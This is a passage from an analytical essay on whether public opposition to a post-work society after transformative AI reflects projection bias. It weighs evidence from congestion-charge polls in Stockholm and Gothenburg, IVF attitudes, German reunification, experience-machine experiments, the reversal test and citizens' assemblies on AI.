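Neither trial shows that people would keep their jobs if they had a secure income for life. A 30-year-old who resigns because of a three-year payment will need work again at 33, with a gap in her record, so keeping her job is prudent even if she dislikes it. If she stays, her tastes may also have little time to change, because she never gets used to being without work.

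Alaska's annual dividend from its oil fund is different, because it goes to nearly every resident and has no end date. Georgarakos and colleagues cite research that found it had only small effects on work. The dividend is far too small to live on, though, so Alaskans still need jobs.

Trials of shorter working weeks let people try more free time while keeping their pay and status. Fan, Schor and colleagues studied 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries that moved to a four-day week for six months with no cut in pay. Employees reported less burnout, better mental health and greater job satisfaction, while employees at 12 comparison companies did not show these improvements. In an earlier British trial, 15% of employees said afterwards that no amount of money would persuade them to return to five days.

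That answer suggests that some people become very attached to free time once they have it, as participants in the mug experiments did to their mugs. Nobody knows how many would have given the same answer before the trial. The employers had also volunteered, and probably expected a shorter week to suit their staff. A person can love having Fridays off because she works the other four days, so we can infer little from the result about how people would feel if every day were free.

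### Living without work while others have jobs

Nearly everyone in these studies lived in a society that expected adults of working age to have jobs. No lottery or cash trial can remove that expectation for everyone at once, as transformative AI might, so the evidence could be misleading in either direction.

Studies of unemployed people probably give too gloomy a picture of life without paid work. Unemployed people face stigma and money worries, and they have free time when their friends do not. Stevenson notes that wellbeing depends both on how much free time people have and on whether they share it with others, as they do at weekends. Many unemployed people also have poor health, which can lower their satisfaction and make it harder to find work. People usually count as unemployed only if they are looking for a job, so surveys of the unemployed leave out many people who are content without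 one.

Retirees may give too hopeful a picture of life without paid work. They can look back on a career, and other people think they have earned their rest. Even the long-term unemployed Germans who retired early had usually paid into the pension system for at least 15 years. Their experience is weak evidence of how a 20-year-old woman would fare if neither she nor her friends ever had a job. She might find other ways to earn respect, or she might lack something that today's pensioners gained at work and kept after they retired.

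Retirees also depend on workers, who have their own reasons to keep pensions going because they expect to draw them later. People in a post-work society would depend on whoever controlled the machines. If the bus driver objects to that dependence, a retired colleague's happiness is not evidence against her objection.

The public's attachment to jobs seems to mean different things in different answers, and the evidence supports some of these more than others. People who say they would keep working after a windfall are mostly right. People are also right that they need company, something to do and the respect of others, and those who choose guaranteed jobs over a guaranteed income are choosing the arrangement they have seen meet these needs.

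The more likely mistake is to assume that nothing else could provide what a job does, or that life without a job would always feel as unemployment does now. Employed people who retire are, on average, as satisfied as before, and unemployed people become more satisfied when others stop expecting them to work. A respondent who pictures her unemployed brother when a pollster describes a post-work society is therefore probably too pessimistic. Part of her error is about what the circumstances would be, and only the rest could be projection bias. None of these studies recorded what people expected before they retired or won the lottery, so they cannot show how large the rest is. They also cannot show that the forecast is wrong for people who would never have worked at all.

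## How public opinion changed after societies changed

Polls taken while a whole society went through a change are better evidence than studies of people who leave work one by one, which cannot show how views would shift if everyone's circumstances changed at once.

Suppose most of a city opposes a new road charge and, some years later, most of it approves. People may have learned that the charge works better or costs them less than they feared. They may have adapted, so the fee no longer annoys them. They may be rationalising, or finding reasons to like something they can't avoid. Or no one may have changed their mind, and young people who never knew free roads may have replaced older opponents. The table lists the evidence that would point to each cause.

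| Cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Learning | Opinion changes mainly among people whose beliefs about the effects have changed |
| Adaptation | Opinion changes gradually among people who live with the new arrangement, even if their beliefs stay the same |
| Rationalising | Opinion jumps once the change is certain or takes effect, before people have had much experience of it |
| Replacement | Younger people hold different views, but people born in the same year do not change theirs |

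These tests can mislead, because a driver who is rationalising may persuade herself that the charge works and so look like someone who has learned something.

Of these causes, only unforeseen adaptation is clear evidence of projection bias. Unforeseen rationalising is harder to classify because it is unclear whether people's tastes have changed or only what they tell themselves.

### Stockholm's congestion charge

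In January 2006, Stockholm began charging drivers between €1 and €2 each time they crossed the boundary of the inner city on a weekday. The charge began as a trial that ended on 31 July. The city held a referendum in September, and the charge became permanent in August 2007.

Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compared six surveys that asked people how they would vote on the congestion charges. Among decided respondents, support fell from 43% in 2004 to 34% in 2005, just before the trial. It was 53% after four months of charges, 65% at the end of 2007 and 68% in 2011. Some surveys covered the whole county and others only the city, where support was about three points higher, but that explains little of the 34-point rise from 2005 to 2011. New voters replacing old ones can't explain much either, since most of the rise happened in about two years.

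Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and queues shortened all over the city. But the share of people who believed the charge reduced congestion rose only modestly in 2006, and by 2010 it was back near its 2004 level, while support stayed high. Even among people who said the charge had no effect, the share of supporters more than tripled from its lowest point. The usual explanation, that people learned the charge worked, therefore does not seem to fully explain the rise in support.

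People could also have learned that the charge would cause them less trouble than they expected. Eliasson cites interviews with drivers who found that life went on much as before. This may be why support rose from 15% to 53% among the people who paid the charge most often. It doesn't explain why support rose about as much among people who never paid it and had little reason to expect trouble.

Eliasson suggests that few people had a settled view of road pricing, so they judged it by comparing it to something familiar. They opposed it if they saw it as a tax and supported it if they saw it as an environmental measure. The comparisons people made changed as the debate changed. The share of newspaper articles that were positive about the charge rose from 3% to 42% once the trial began. A post-work society is at least as unfamiliar as road pricing was, and it may remind one respondent of unemployment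 and another of retirement.

Stockholm residents underreported how much their driving and opinions had changed. Private car trips across the boundary fell by about 30%, but the reductions drivers reported add up to only 5% to 10%. In 2006, 29% of respondents said they had become more positive about the charge that year. When surveyors asked about 2006 again in 2007, only 13% said so. Pollsters who rely on memory may therefore miss much of a change in opinion, so they need a record of what people said at the time.

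### Liking what is already there

Stockholm's experience fits status quo bias. Suppose a charge of €2 saves a driver ten minutes. Before it starts, she sees the €2 as a loss and the ten minutes as a gain. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, so she may oppose the charge. Once she is used to paying, abolishing the charge would mean losing the ten minutes, so she may oppose that too. The same asymmetry led owners of coffee mugs to ask more for them than buyers would pay.

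Gothenburg introduced its own congestion charge in January 2013, which let researchers test this. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2014), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, surveyed residents by post before and after. They attribute most of the rise in support to status quo bias, and none of it to benefits that were larger than people expected. Hess and Börjesson (2019), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, reached a similar conclusion from data on four cities.

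The term "status quo bias" describes a pattern without explaining its cause. A driver might prefer the present arrangement because she has adapted to it, because she has convinced herself that it is good, or because she does not want the bother of another change.

Stockholm's referendum also doesn't fit the idea perfectly. The charge had been off for several weeks when the city voted, so support should have dropped if people simply liked whatever was in place. But 53% voted for the charge, about the same as in the spring, or a few points lower if we allow for the difference between city and county. Perhaps voters saw the charge as normal and the summer without it as an interruption. Or the returning traffic may have reminded them what the charge had done, which would mean they had learned from experience.

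Some habits also outlasted the charge. Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012) report in *The Stockholm congestion charges* that traffic stayed 5% to 10% below its 2005 level during the year without charges. They think some drivers may have found a way to travel that suited them better, and others may have already paid for an alternative, such as a motorcycle.

None of this shows that the people who said no in 2005 made a forecasting error. The surveys asked how they would vote at the time, not how they expected to vote in five years, so a driver may have opposed the charge while expecting to get used to it.

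### The days around a change

If people rationalise, their views should shift as soon as a change takes effect, before they have time to learn or adapt. The psychologist Kristin Laurin looked for such a shift in three field studies, reported in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives the numbers of participants.

In San Francisco, Laurin asked 29 people about a ban on selling plastic water bottles the day before it began, and another 50 people in the following week. The second group viewed the ban more favourably. This is weak evidence because the groups were small and made up of different people.

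In Ontario, 248 smokers said how much of their smoking took place in parks, on restaurant patios and in other places where a new law would soon ban it. About half answered again two days before the ban, and the rest two days after it. Those who answered after the ban said they had smoked less in those places than they had originally reported, while the others gave much the same answers as before. Laurin thinks they played down their old habit to make the ban less upsetting. But people often reconstruct their past from their present, as the Stockholm surveys suggest. Someone who has just stopped smoking on patios may misremember how often she did it even if she has no wish to feel better.

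The third study is the most convincing. Laurin asked the same 621 Americans about Donald Trump in December 2016, in the week before his inauguration, and in the three days after it. After the inauguration, participants were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about him as more negative. This also held for people who said they had learned nothing new about him and for people who disliked his performance at the inauguration.

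In *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (Association for Psychological Science), Laurin concludes that polls about a new initiative will overestimate the opposition to it once it takes effect. This goes somewhat beyond her data, because her follow-ups came within days and do not show whether the warmer feelings lasted. In Stockholm, support kept rising for more than a year, which a reaction lasting a few days cannot explain.

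Earlier experiments suggest that people rationalise only what seems certain. In one experiment in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012), 76 students read that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. Some also read that the limits would definitely become law, and others that they would become law if most officials voted for them, which was likely. Compared with students who read only the recommendation, those told the limits were certain liked them more, and those told they were likely liked them less. Both effects appeared among frequent drivers but not among people who seldom drove. A second experiment, with 258 Americans, found the same pattern for a ban on using phones while driving if the ban would apply in the United States, but certainty made no difference if it would apply in India.

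Respondents who reject a post-work society are also judging a change that may never happen, and some of their opposition may be resistance of this kind. That resistance could fade if people came to see the change as inevitable, even if the change itself were no better.

The experiments match Stockholm only in part. Support there fell before the trial and rose once it began, but the fall was steepest among people who did not expect to pay, and such people hardly reacted in the experiments. A broken promise is a more likely reason for the fall, because Stockholm's mayor had pledged before the 2002 election that there would be no road tolls. If support later rose because drivers came to accept their own loss, it should have risen most among those who paid, but it rose by about the same amount in every group.

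People sometimes do the opposite of rationalising. PsyPost's *Cognitive dissonance might help explain why Republicans lost faith* describes a study in which Republicans became less likely to consider the 2020 American election legitimate as evidence accumulated that Joe Biden had won. They may have thought the result could still be overturned, in which case it didn't yet seem certain to them.

### Where opposition lasted

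Gothenburg's charge never became as popular as Stockholm's. *The Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017) reports that support was 27% just before the charge began. Support rose afterwards, but in September 2014, 20 months after the charge began, 55% of voters voted to abolish it. A poll soon after the referendum found 51% in favour of the charge, perhaps differing from the vote because supporters were more willing to answer the poll. The charge remained in place and increased in 2015, and by March 2016 support was falling again.

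People did become less hostile to the charge at first. Mistra Urban Futures' *Lessons Learned from the Implementation in Gothenburg* (2017) found that attitudes improved among both commuters who changed how they travelled and those who kept driving and paid, although the charge did not affect how satisfied they were with their travel. This again suggests that discovering benefits did not cause the improvement.

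Later experience may have turned people against the charge. Much of the revenue was meant for a rail tunnel under the city, which one analysis expected to return less than half its cost. Public debate shifted to the tunnel's poor value, and support for the tunnel fell as well. Gothenburg also had less congestion to relieve than Stockholm, and more of its low-income residents drove to work. Residents who opposed the charge in 2012 because they expected to pay for something of little use to them had a reasonable case, and getting used to paying did not weaken that case.

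Comparisons between cities also leave out cities that never introduced a charge. Edinburgh voted before any charge took effect, and a clear majority rejected it, according to Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*. Had the charge gone ahead, Edinburgh's voters might have come to support it, as Stockholm's did, or stayed divided, like Gothenburg's. If politicians tend to drop plans that people would have continued to dislike, the changes that survived will make the public look more adaptable than it is.

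### Test-tube babies

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, is a popular example of a technology that people came to accept. The first baby conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in England on 25 July 1978. Less than two weeks later, Gallup asked 2,684 American adults about the procedure. According to Kiefer's *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*, 60% favoured it, 28% opposed it and 53% said they would use it if they could not otherwise have a child.

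Gallup conducted its poll after Louise Brown was born, so it cannot show that her birth changed anyone's mind. Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* criticizes commentators for citing a public turnaround on IVF to predict that people will also get used to cloning and "designer babies". It argues that the public's first reaction to IVF was approval. If opinion did improve when Brown was born, an obvious possible explanation is that people learned IVF could produce a normal baby, which some doctors had doubted.

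Australian polls cover a longer period. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) combines 14 surveys of about 1,000 people each. Approval of IVF for infertile married couples was 77% in 1981, fell 8 points the next year after bad publicity, and reached 86% in 2001.

Over 20 years, approval could plausibly rise because younger people replace older ones in the population. Suppose that a third of the people in the 2001 survey had been too young for the 1981 one, that 95% of them approved, and that approval among everyone else was still 77%. Total approval would then be 83%, which is two-thirds of the actual rise, even if nobody had changed their mind. Each survey interviewed new people, so an analyst would have to compare people born in the same years across the surveys to find out how much of the rise came from replacement.

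Approval can also rise without opposition falling. Between 1982 and 1993, approval of donating spare embryos to other couples rose from 45% to 65%. Disapproval was 30% in both years, while the undecided share fell from 25% to 5%. Judging by these totals, the new approval came from people who had been undecided.

On surrogacy, by contrast, many undecided people seem to have come to disapprove. In 1982, 44% of Australians disapproved of another woman carrying a couple's embryo. In 1993, 59% disapproved of commercial surrogacy, although only 36% disapproved of altruistic surrogacy. The 1982 question did not mention payment, so part of the increase may be due to wording. Even so, most Australians disapproved of paid surrogacy after 11 years of public discussion.

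Some objections to IVF have also persisted despite its wide acceptance. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that in May 2024, 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable, but only 49% thought it moral to destroy frozen embryos created through IVF, and 43% disagreed. People might likewise come to enjoy their free time in a post-work society and still object to who owns the machines.

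### East Germans after reunification

These changes were all small compared with the end of paid work. German reunification in 1990 was closer in scale, since it replaced the economic system in which East Germans had lived for over 40 years. East Germans had not been able to choose that system to suit their tastes, so differences between them and West Germans are good evidence of how the system affected people.

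Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, found that East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did after reunification. Their earlier working paper, *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, reports the same for redistribution, even after adjusting for East Germans having more to gain from it. The difference between East and West was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. Age alone does not explain this, because West Germans grow old too.

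The views of East and West Germans were converging, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the difference would take one to two generations to disappear. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) found that East Germans still favored redistribution more strongly than West Germans 27 years after reunification, and that convergence had slowed considerably.

Some convergence would have happened even if no East German had changed her mind, because the oldest people held the most distinctive views and died first. But generational replacement has not removed the difference. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* finds signs of it among people born after reunification, who cannot have adapted to a system they never lived in. This suggests that parents passed their views on.

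Researchers are less sure how communism produced the difference. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* mentions both teaching in schools and getting used to a large public sector, but only the second would be adaptation.

The German results are partial evidence against projection bias in surveys about a post-work society. A worker who says she would still value jobs 20 years after they disappeared may be right, and her children may agree with her. But the results also suggest that people who grew up with secure incomes from the state would tend to want such incomes more than today's respondents do.

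Reunification is also the only case here where researchers recorded how satisfied people expected to be with their lives. Frijters, New and Shields (2002), in *Individual Rationality and Learning*, used German panel data to compare East Germans' forecasts with the satisfaction they later reported. In the first years, East Germans expected much larger gains than they got, and the error was largest among the young, the poorly educated and people with children. The published version, *How well do individuals predict their future life satisfaction?* (2009), finds that by 1994 their expectations were correct on average.

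They probably misjudged what would happen more than how they would feel about it. Someone who expected Western living standards within three years and lost her job instead was wrong about the economy, whether or not she also misjudged how prosperity would feel. People also revised their expectations quickly once they saw how things were going, which suggests they were learning from events. Still, they had looked forward to a great social change and expected too much of it. The roughly one-fifth of Americans who welcome a world without work could be making the same mistake.

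### Reading polls from before and after

Most people in both Swedish cities opposed the congestion charge before it began. Support just beforehand was 34% in Stockholm and 27% in Gothenburg. Within a few years, most people in Stockholm approved of the charge, while Gothenburg had voted to abolish it. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the first polls alone. A government that cites such cases to dismiss opposition to a post-work society would be assuming that its public will come to approve, as Stockholm's did.

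Approval after a change does not prove that the change was good. Stockholm's road charge gained supporters even among people who thought it did nothing, and some Americans came to like a president more just after watching him perform badly. People may approve of whatever they are left with, and philosophers worry that such adaptive preferences can hide real losses. Officials can also judge a road charge by counting cars and timing journeys. There is no comparable measure of whether a life without work is going well, so judgements about it would have to rely more on people's approval.

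Approval of a change is better evidence that people prefer it if they can still go back. Stockholm's voters had recently driven both with and without the congestion charge, and they could have voted to end it. A region could similarly try guaranteed incomes while keeping its old jobs open, then hold a vote some years later. If researchers also recorded residents' expectations beforehand, they could distinguish wrong predictions about what would happen from wrong predictions about how much residents would like it. This would not help if transformative AI had already removed the jobs, because residents would have no alternative to vote for.

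## Judgments about radically different lives

Nobody can yet judge a post-work society from experience, but researchers can ask people to judge a description of an unfamiliar life, then change one detail and see whether their answers change. They have done this with several things that advanced AI might offer, including simulated worlds and material abundance.

### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* includes his 1989 version, in which people decide whether to plug in for life. They would forget having plugged in, and everyone else could have a machine too, so nobody would have to stay out to help others.

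Nozick expected most people to refuse, and took this as a sign that they care about more than how life feels from the inside. Many philosophers have since used the example against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) asked 79 students Nozick's original question, and 84% chose reality.

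Nozick's example is relevant to surveys about a post-work society because it stipulates that people who plug into the experience machine will enjoy it. Anyone who accepts this and still refuses is not underestimating how happy she would be, so projection bias cannot explain her answer. She is like the bus driver who expects that games and long breakfasts would content her and rejects a post-work life for that reason.

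However, many people do not accept what Nozick asks them to assume. About a third of the students who refused Weijers's offer gave reasons that contradicted the description, for example that the machine might malfunction. Others said they had responsibilities to their families. In a study by Löhr, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had imagined the machine incorrectly in some way, compared with 39% of other people. A pollster who promises the driver a secure income should expect many respondents to disregard the promise too.

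### Learning that you are already inside

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice. He asked students to imagine being told that their whole life so far had been a computer program, then asked whether they would like to unplug. Among students who were told nothing about their real life, 54% wanted to return to it, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. Only 13% did when told they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

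Students who cared only about reality would have left in all three cases, and students who cared only about pleasure would presumably have left for Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard adds that people may also be avoiding risk, and points to users of virtual worlds such as Second Life who find meaning in simulated experiences.

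Each version of the question went to only 24 students, so the 54% and the 50% differ by one person. The reversed version also still has a status quo, but it is now life in the machine. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that a student who prefers things as they are will now favour the machine.

Weijers tried to give neither option this advantage. He described a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has enjoyed his time in the machine much more. When asked what would be best for Boris, 54.5% of respondents chose the machine, compared with 16% who chose it when asked Nozick's original question.

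Status quo bias may explain less of this gap than it seems to. Weijers changed the question in stages, and his slides for a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), give the effect of each change. Removing distractions from the story raised the share choosing the machine by 16 points, and having people choose for a stranger raised it by another 12. The only change aimed directly at the status quo, splitting the stranger's past evenly between the machine and reality, added 12 more.

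Someone who leaves a simulation also leaves everyone she knows there. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes a visitor to reality who meets his father and finds, after a few conversations, that this is not the man he knows as Dad. If he goes back to the machine, it may simply be because he wants to be with his family.

Weijers later tested how much relationships matter. Of 140 Americans, 42% said they should accept a permanent place in a machine. Another 101 people read that their family and friends had all moved into machines of their own, and 68% of this group would accept. Much of what looks like attachment to the status quo may therefore be attachment to particular people, which is not irrational. A post-work society would disrupt the driver's relationships less than the machine would, because she would lose the company at the depot but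 keep her sister and her neighbours.

In the same data, people who had often felt depressed in the past week were more likely to choose the machine. This could be projection bias, if they assumed their low mood would last, or they may really have had more to gain from it. The link may also be due to chance, because Weijers examined many characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons.

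### How much people care about reality

Life in the machine would be less real but more enjoyable, so a person could value reality and still think that Boris should give it up for so much more happiness. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people chose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or believed that it would be safer or more pleasant.

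The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this study as badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this objection and asked them to explain their choices. Only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A more serious limitation is that choosing reality in this version did not require giving up any happiness, so someone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose it. The result is good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but it does not show how much happiness they would sacrifice for it.

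When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that would make people feel wonderful without simulating a world, the share who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. A post-work society is closer to the pill in this respect, since the driver's friends and meals would be as real as they are now. If she objects that life without a job would be unreal, she probably means that her efforts would no longer make a difference to anyone.

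### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, treat status quo bias as an error of judgment, not just a fondness for the familiar. Their evidence includes a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had reliable power while others paid less and had more interruptions. Roughly 60% of each group preferred the service they already had, and about 6% preferred the other group's.

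Bostrom and Ord's test for status quo bias begins when someone judges that more of something would be bad. Their main example is intelligence, which they imagine a safe treatment could increase. They then ask whether less would be good. A person who rejects that too must believe that the present amount is better than anything slightly above or below it. For most quantities that can vary widely, few amounts have this property, so it would be a coincidence if the present one did. The burden is therefore on her to explain why the present amount is best. If she cannot, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

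The test applies easily to hours of paid work, though Bostrom and Ord do not discuss them. Suppose the driver works 38 hours a week and thinks society would be worse if everyone worked either 34 hours or 42. Her employer and her union may have settled on 38 for reasons that had little to do with what makes a good life, so she needs to explain why 38 is better than both.

But the test has much less force when pollsters ask about a post-work society, where people work zero hours. The driver might rate a society with a 38-hour week at 6 out of 10, one with a 20-hour week at 8, and one without work at 3. She would turn down both zero hours and 60 without any status quo bias, because her ideal is 20. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, since a wide range is more likely to contain the level someone likes best.

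A pollster could learn more by asking how many hours would be ideal. If people who work 25 hours say 25 and people who work 45 say 45, they resemble the electricity customers. Some will have chosen their hours to suit their tastes, so the best evidence would come from people whose employers set their hours.

### Three replies to the test

The driver could admit that 38 hours is not ideal and still oppose a change because the transition would be too disruptive. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States, which has been reluctant to adopt the metric system even though few people doubt it is better. They add that a society goes through such a disruption once, while the benefits last. But a 60-year-old driver may spend much of her remaining life in the upheaval, and younger people would enjoy most of the benefits.

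She could also appeal to risk. Bostrom and Ord answer that unknown consequences may be better than anyone expects, so uncertainty favours the status quo only if the likely losses outweigh the likely gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, who debate whether to become as intelligent as we are but cannot foresee poetry or music. This answer is less convincing when a change is hard to undo. Workers who give up the leverage that their labour provides may be unable to regain it if the payments later stop, whereas they can still make the change later if they wait.

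The driver might instead say that she is attached to what she has. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, and about 90% declined to swap. They accept that growing fond of a mug need not be irrational, but reply that someone judging what would be best for society has to do more than report her own preferences. She should consider the distress people would feel at losing their jobs, but projection bias may lead her to overestimate it.

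In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel defends attachment more fully, arguing that it can be rational to favour valuable things because they already exist. On this view, a fishing town could reasonably keep its trade even if it could have a slightly better way of life. The argument would not justify keeping a job that had little value.

Bostrom and Ord designed a second test, the double reversal test, to take these replies into account. In their example, a poison in the water lowers everyone's intelligence, and people use a permanent treatment to offset the damage. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were at the start. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to add new poison to prevent this. If the gain is welcome at that point, despite its drawbacks and risks, the treatment would have been a good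 idea even without the poison.

For work, we could imagine a crop disease that doubles the labour needed to keep everyone fed and housed. People build machines to do the extra work, and the working week stays at 38 hours. When the disease dies out, hours will fall by half unless someone invents new tasks. If inventing tasks to keep hours up seems absurd, a shorter week would have been good even before the disease. But many people might not find it absurd, since a majority in Pew's 2017 survey supported paying people for tasks that machines could do.

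Bostrom and Ord also apply their test to lifespan. The US President's Council on Bioethics had worried that much longer lives might lose some of their worth. It did not want shorter lives either, though it said the present average was not necessarily ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that anyone who rejects both directions should justify keeping the present length. This challenge applies more strongly to someone who turns down five more healthy years than to someone who turns down five hundred, for the same reason that the test is of little use in judging whether to abolish work altogether.

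### Why descriptions of utopia disappoint

People also seem lukewarm about societies that offer abundance. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky asked several hundred people to rate descriptions of ideal societies, some from existing writings and some his own. None averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale. In the best-rated society, people could do whatever they liked as long as they left others alone, and everyone could afford whatever they wanted.

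Single features did much better. Karnofsky, in *Visualizing Utopia*, reports averages of at least 4.5 for a world without hunger, one without violent conflict, and one without discrimination by race or gender. People evidently agree more easily on what to remove from the present world than on what to add.

Karnofsky thinks utopias sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because everyone seems to live the same way, and alien because so much of ordinary life is missing. This is his own explanation, not a count of the reasons respondents gave. He illustrates it with *Walden Two*, a novel about a community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on things like music, chess and tennis. Each sentence of the description sounds like an improvement to him, but he imagines himself playing tennis half-heartedly and wondering what the point is.

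A low average can also hide enthusiasm. If half of respondents rate a society 5 and the other half rate it 2, the average is 3.5, even though half would love to live there. This may be common, since a single way of life rarely suits everyone. It is less of a problem for a post-work society that lets people live in many different ways, but if a pollster describes such a society in two sentences, respondents have to imagine daily life there themselves.

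People who approach a radically different society gradually may judge it differently. Karnofsky suggests that someone from 300 years ago would be horrified by much of modern life, but might have felt fine about it after living through every step. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether they would have learned that their fears were mistaken or merely got used to what they feared.

One of Karnofsky's imagined worlds lets people choose between several societies and return after ten years to choose again. This would protect them from a bad forecast at the start, but their second choice would still reflect tastes that the first society had helped form.

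### Wanting to be needed

A pollster could reverse the status quo, as De Brigard did, by asking the driver to imagine that she grew up in a post-work society and that someone now proposes to introduce jobs. This would leave any projection bias in place, because she would have to imagine a childhood in a world without jobs and would judge it with the tastes of someone who drives a bus. De Brigard's students, by contrast, could keep imagining the life they knew and had only to suppose that it was simulated.

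A closer version would keep the bus driver's present life and change one fact about it. Suppose she learns that buses have been able to drive themselves for years, and that the city keeps her driving because officials think the job is good for her. She can carry on as before or stop working on full pay. If she carries on, she may be attached to her routine or value the company at the depot. If she stops, she probably cared about being useful to her passengers, much as people who refuse the experience machine care about actually writing the novel.

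Wanting to be useful is not a bias, but it gives a driver little reason to prefer a guaranteed job that exists only to keep her busy.

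## Citizens' assemblies and exercises in imagining the future

A citizens' assembly would give people several days to imagine a society without work, whereas a poll that describes one in two sentences gives respondents perhaps a minute. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, organisers pick members of the public at random to reflect the wider population, and the members explore a question together and recommend policies.

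EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly on AI that EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland and asked people to fill in a questionnaire. Of the 734 who did, 177 were willing to take part over two weekends. The organisers drew 40 members from these volunteers by lottery, adjusting each person's chances so that the assembly would roughly match the region in age, sex, education and political views. On the first weekend, the members questioned experts and two national politicians and listed their concerns. On the second, they chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals.

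The driver could use such a weekend to find out who would pay her income in a post-work society, and whether her friends would be free in the afternoon too. If her "no" rested on a mistake about either, she could change it. She could also attach conditions to a "yes", such as a court being able to force the state to keep paying. The weekend would also leave time to ask her whether she rejects a life without work even though she expects to be content in it.

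On Monday, though, she goes back to driving the bus. The assembly has changed what she knows but not her circumstances, so any projection bias remains. Talking to the other members may not help much. When 40 people guess the weight of an ox, some guess too high and others too low, and the errors largely cancel out. If most of the 40 have jobs and project their attachment to them, their errors are in the same direction and don't cancel out. Most of the Swiss members were working, and very few were unemployed.

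The lottery also cannot fully correct for who volunteers. Only about one in forty of the people EPFL contacted volunteered, and they may be unusually interested in AI or worried about it.

### What assemblies on AI have asked

The best-known American example took place in Snohomish County, Washington, in spring 2026. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* gives the question the assembly began with, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that participants worked a total of more than 1,000 hours over three weekends.

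Stanford University researchers use a related method, the deliberative poll, in which people answer a questionnaire before and after discussing a topic in small groups. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports on a poll about AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the poll's guiding questions. California consulted its residents in two stages. Anyone could contribute online, and a smaller group reflecting the state's workforce would then discuss the ideas (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) gives the results.

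| Place and date | Participants | Question | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snohomish County, spring 2026 | 40 residents, three weekends | How should local government use AI? | 35 recommendations, including that humans always make final decisions |
| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40 residents, four days | Members chose the issues | 20 proposals, including a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses |
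| United States and India, November 2025 | 503 people, online | How should AI agents be used, and where are they most valuable? | Support for low-risk tasks, and openness to riskier ones with safeguards |
| California, May to October 2026 | Any resident, then smaller forums | How is AI affecting work and the economy, and what should government do? | Strongest support for making AI companies answer for harm, limiting the effects of AI's resource use, and safety rules |

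All four concerned AI that people use now or changes they expect soon, not life after transformative AI. So did a deliberative poll in October 2025 about algorithms that make decisions in areas such as hiring and housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the poll, which had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The researchers compared them with 340 people in control groups, which helps to separate the effect of the discussions from that of the news.

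No global assembly has filled the gap. In September 2026, the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance, was still running workshops on how to design community assemblies.

The Swiss members came closest to judging a different kind of society. They wrote that an "all-AI" world appealed to none of them, and asked that everyone remain free to choose whether to use AI. They also wanted more money for sports clubs, theatre and other places where people meet. A post-work society could offer all of this, so their statement is weak evidence of whether they would reject one.

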